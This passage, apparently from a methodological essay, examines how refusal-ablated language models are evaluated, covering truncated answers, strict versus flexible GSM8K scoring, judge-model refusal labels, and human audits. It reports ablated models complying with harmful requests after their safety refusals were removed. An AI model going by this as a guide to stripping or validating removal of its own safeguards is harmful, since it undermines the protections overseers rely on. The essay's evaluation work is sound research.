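The loss would probably have been larger with a higher length limit. The original would have stayed at 74.3% if every answer the limit cut off had turned out wrong, and reached about 88% if every one had turned out right. The damaged version's range is only 68.8% to 71.0%. The loss could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points, so truncation can't have reversed the order of these two, but it may have hidden most of the difference. Another ablated version scored 71.7%, with about 17% of its answers cut off. It and the original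 both got about 86% of their finished answers right, so its apparent loss of 2.6 points may be entirely due to truncation.

Some ablated models write longer answers than the original, which lowers their scores. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* reports three figures for each model on the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

| | Original | One ablated version |
|---|---|---|
| Score with empty answers counted as wrong | 82.0% | 66.9% |
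| Empty answers | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| Score among the other answers | 88.7% | 88.0% |

An empty answer here means the model used its whole allowance on reasoning. The tester concludes that the ablated version's mathematical ability is intact and that it lost 15 points because its reasoning got stuck in loops. Looping could explain the result, but the 317 unanswered problems may also be harder than the rest, so comparing the models on the problems both finished would be a better test.

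### Raising the limit and scoring again

Experimenters can correct for truncation without discarding their existing results:

- Record whether each reply ended by itself or reached the limit, and report the share of cut-off replies for each model.
- Run the cut-off questions again with a much higher limit, for both models, and rescore them.
- Repeat until very few replies reach the limit, or until a higher limit no longer reduces their number.

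The last step separates long answers from circular ones. A model that was making progress will finish if the token limit is raised, while one that is repeating itself will continue until it reaches the new limit. Such repetition is a real failure, and it counts as collateral damage if the ablation caused it.

A separate count also helps catch faults in the test. In the E4B comparison, 108 of the original's 400 replies to harmful requests were empty because the server had failed while reporting success. The tester noticed and reran those requests. In the complete results, the original complied with about 31% of the requests. If the lost replies were typical, counting them all as refusals would have raised its refusal rate by about 8 percentage points.

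There is a case for a tight token limit, because every token takes time and money. Someone who can use only 256 tokens per answer would get more correct answers from the concise version of Qwen3.5-27B. Researchers can report this as a gain in efficiency by giving the limit next to the score, but they shouldn't describe it as an improvement in mathematical ability.

### The right number in the wrong place

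A complete answer can still get no credit because of its format, as happened with malformed patches in the Java repairs. On GSM8K, strict matching accepts an answer only if it follows the marker "####", while flexible matching takes the last number in the reply.

One Gemma 4 E4B version scored 60.4% under strict matching and 81.0% under flexible matching, while the original scored 87.0% and 88.0%. The version therefore seems to have lost about 27 points under strict matching and 7 under flexible matching. About 20 points of the apparent strict-matching loss come from correct numbers in the wrong format. The version's makers had also fine-tuned it, so ablation may not have caused either loss.

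Flexible matching also weakens the claim about gains. Of the 16 versions that beat the original under strict matching, 13 still beat it under flexible matching, one ties and two score lower.

Ablation may well make a model worse at following a format. On IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions, 22 of the 23 ablated versions scored below the original and one equalled it. An ablated model that solves as many problems as before could therefore lose points under strict matching. It can also gain points without solving more problems, if the original adds commentary that the ablated model leaves out.

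Flexible matching also makes errors. If a reply ends "She has 18 eggs left, enough for 2 days", the program takes the last number, 2, as the answer. It may also give credit for a cut-off reply whose last intermediate number happens to be right. The original Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.9% under strict matching but 75.9% under flexible matching, perhaps because it often kept writing after its marked answer. Switching from strict to flexible matching also changed how the ablated versions compared with the original. One version's lead grew from about 8 points to 11, while another went from 0.4 points ahead to 1.1 behind.

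Since neither rule is right by default, a sensible procedure is to apply both and read the replies on which they disagree, without knowing which model wrote them. With 1,319 problems and a typical disagreement of 1%, that is about 13 replies per model.

Format can also distort tests in which the model writes nothing. When Abliterlitics first ran the multiple-choice benchmarks, the chat template opened a reasoning section just before the program read the probabilities of the options. This left the model positioned to generate reasoning instead of an answer letter, which lowered scores by about 25 points. The tester caught the error because the model scored 39% on HellaSwag, where about 79% was expected. If only one model in a pair were affected, the comparison would show a large gain or loss even with no refusals and no change in ability.

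### Refusals that contain an answer

Everything in the earlier sections that depends on the answer rate also depends on correct refusal labels. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, checked their labels unusually carefully. They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa, and used a list of refusal phrases and a small judging model to find refusals. Three people who couldn't see the judging model's reasoning then reviewed 500 of the replies it had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 replies (27.2%) contained a real answer.

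The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, so the task wasn't especially ambiguous for people. In many of the disputed replies, the model said it had no data and then gave an estimate. In others, it declined to give a personal opinion but gave the requested number as an illustration. Sometimes it dropped the role it had been asked to play, which the judge seems to have mistaken for a refusal.

Such errors move replies between "refused", "wrong" and "correct". In the earlier example, the original model gave 20 refusals, 16 wrong answers and 64 correct ones. Suppose reviewers find that 5 of the 20 refusals contain an answer, and that 3 of those 5 are right.

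| | Judge's labels | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | 16 | 18 |
| Correct | 64 | 67 |
| Accuracy among answered | 80% | 79% |
| Ceiling on the gain from ending refusals | 20 points | 15 points |

Suppose an ablated model gives the same answers but without the disclaimers on those five. Under the judge's labels, its score is 3 points higher and its answer rate 5 points higher, although it is no more able or willing to answer.

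Label errors may have little effect on an average over many models but a large effect on the result for one model. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often models refused sensitive questions than everyday ones. Relabelling the disputed replies reduced the average difference across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. For Fanar, a small Arabic-focused model that often gives long, hedged replies, the difference fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points. Most ablation studies cover only a few models, so a single wordy model can determine the overall result.

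The researchers also looked for answers behind the genuine refusals. At the first word of each refusal, they read the probabilities the model gave to the options on the survey's answer scale. On 29 sensitive questions, these hidden answers were slightly closer to the real survey averages than the answers models gave freely, by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the replies that a rule-based check flagged as containing an answer raised the difference to 0.030, so label errors had diluted the effect.

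This is useful evidence that a model that refuses a question may still have a reasonable answer to it. It doesn't show that refusing models have more knowledge, because the refused questions differ from the answered ones, and the gap in averages disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. The method also works only with fixed answer options, so it wouldn't recover a program or a proof.

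### Why the errors may differ after ablation

A labelling method will probably make different mistakes on the original and ablated models, because ablation is meant to change the wording these methods rely on. If the mistakes were the same, they would partly cancel in the comparison.

Phrase matching, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot", takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but an ablated model may use such a phrase and then answer anyway. According to FriendliAI's page on the Qwen3.5-27B test, three ablated versions gave 1,200 replies to harmful requests. Fifty of these began with refusal language or ethical disclaimers and then complied in full. The automatic classifier had labelled all 50 as refusals, and the tester corrected them by hand. The original model refused 398 of its 400 requests, so almost none of its replies could have been mislabelled this way.

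The errors can also differ from one ablated version to the next. In the Gemma 4 12B comparison, phrase matching put compliance 13.3 points below the judging model's figure for one version and 8.0 points above it for another. Abliterlitics treats the judge as correct but reports no human audit of it with these figures, and the disagreement alone shows only that at least one method is wrong.

A judging model can detect a refusal that contains no stock phrase, but its labels depend on its instructions. In the Gemma 4 12B test, the judge counted replies that went in circles without producing any content as refusals. In the Qwen tests, the same tester counted unfinished replies as compliance if the reasoning was heading towards it. The first rule would count damage from ablation as remaining refusals, and the second would count it as compliance.

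How a study defines refusal can matter more than how accurately it detects it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia and counted any failure to produce a usable completion as a refusal. They detected refusals with a phrase list, which flagged no proper completions and found 98.5% of the refusals in a manual check of 504 replies. But of 1,743 such failures, only 38 were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

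The refusal rate in that study is therefore 13% by the broad definition and 0.3% by the narrow one. Haq and Saldías reasonably use the broad one, because an evasion denies the user help just as a refusal does. But it could be misleading in an ablation study, because a model that asks for the full prompt may have misunderstood a sentence fragment, and ablating refusal wouldn't necessarily change that. Haq and Saldías also built the phrase list from a sample of replies to the same kind of prompt, so the list might be less accurate for an ablated model that words its evasions differently.

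### Auditing both models

The review by Zahraei and colleagues covered only replies that the judge had labelled as refusals, so it shows how many of those labels were wrong but not how many refusals the judge missed. An audit for an ablation study should also sample replies labelled as answers, and should sample the original and ablated models separately. The reviewers should see the replies in random order, without the automatic label, the score or the model's name.

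The results can then correct the refusal rate. If f is the share of replies that the detector flags, p the share of flagged replies that reviewers confirm as refusals, and m the share of unflagged replies that they find to be refusals, then

refusal rate = f × p + (1 − f) × m

Suppose the detector flags 20% of the original model's replies and 5% of the ablated model's. Reviewers confirm that 75% of the original model's flagged replies are refusals and find refusals in 1% of the others. For the ablated model, the figures are 40% and 3%. The corrected refusal rates are about 16% and 5%, so ablation reduced refusals by 11 points, while the detector showed a reduction of 15 points.

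The samples have to be fairly large. With 500 replies, the 27.2% error rate has a margin of about 4 points either way, which would grow to nearly 9 with only 100 replies.

A separate category for partial and hedged answers would spare reviewers some forced choices between "refusal" and "answer". XSTest's annotators already had a category for partial refusals, and Zahraei and colleagues recommend graded labels as future work. For coding and mathematics, reviewers could distinguish clear refusals, hedged replies that contain an answer, evasive replies that contain none, ordinary answers and unfinished replies. The scoring program should check every reply for a correct answer, whatever its label, so that a correct answer with a disclaimer still earns the point. Experimenters can then calculate the answer rate twice, counting hedged replies first as answers and then as refusals. If ablation appears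 to improve accuracy among answered questions under only one of these rules, the improvement depends on how hedged replies are counted.
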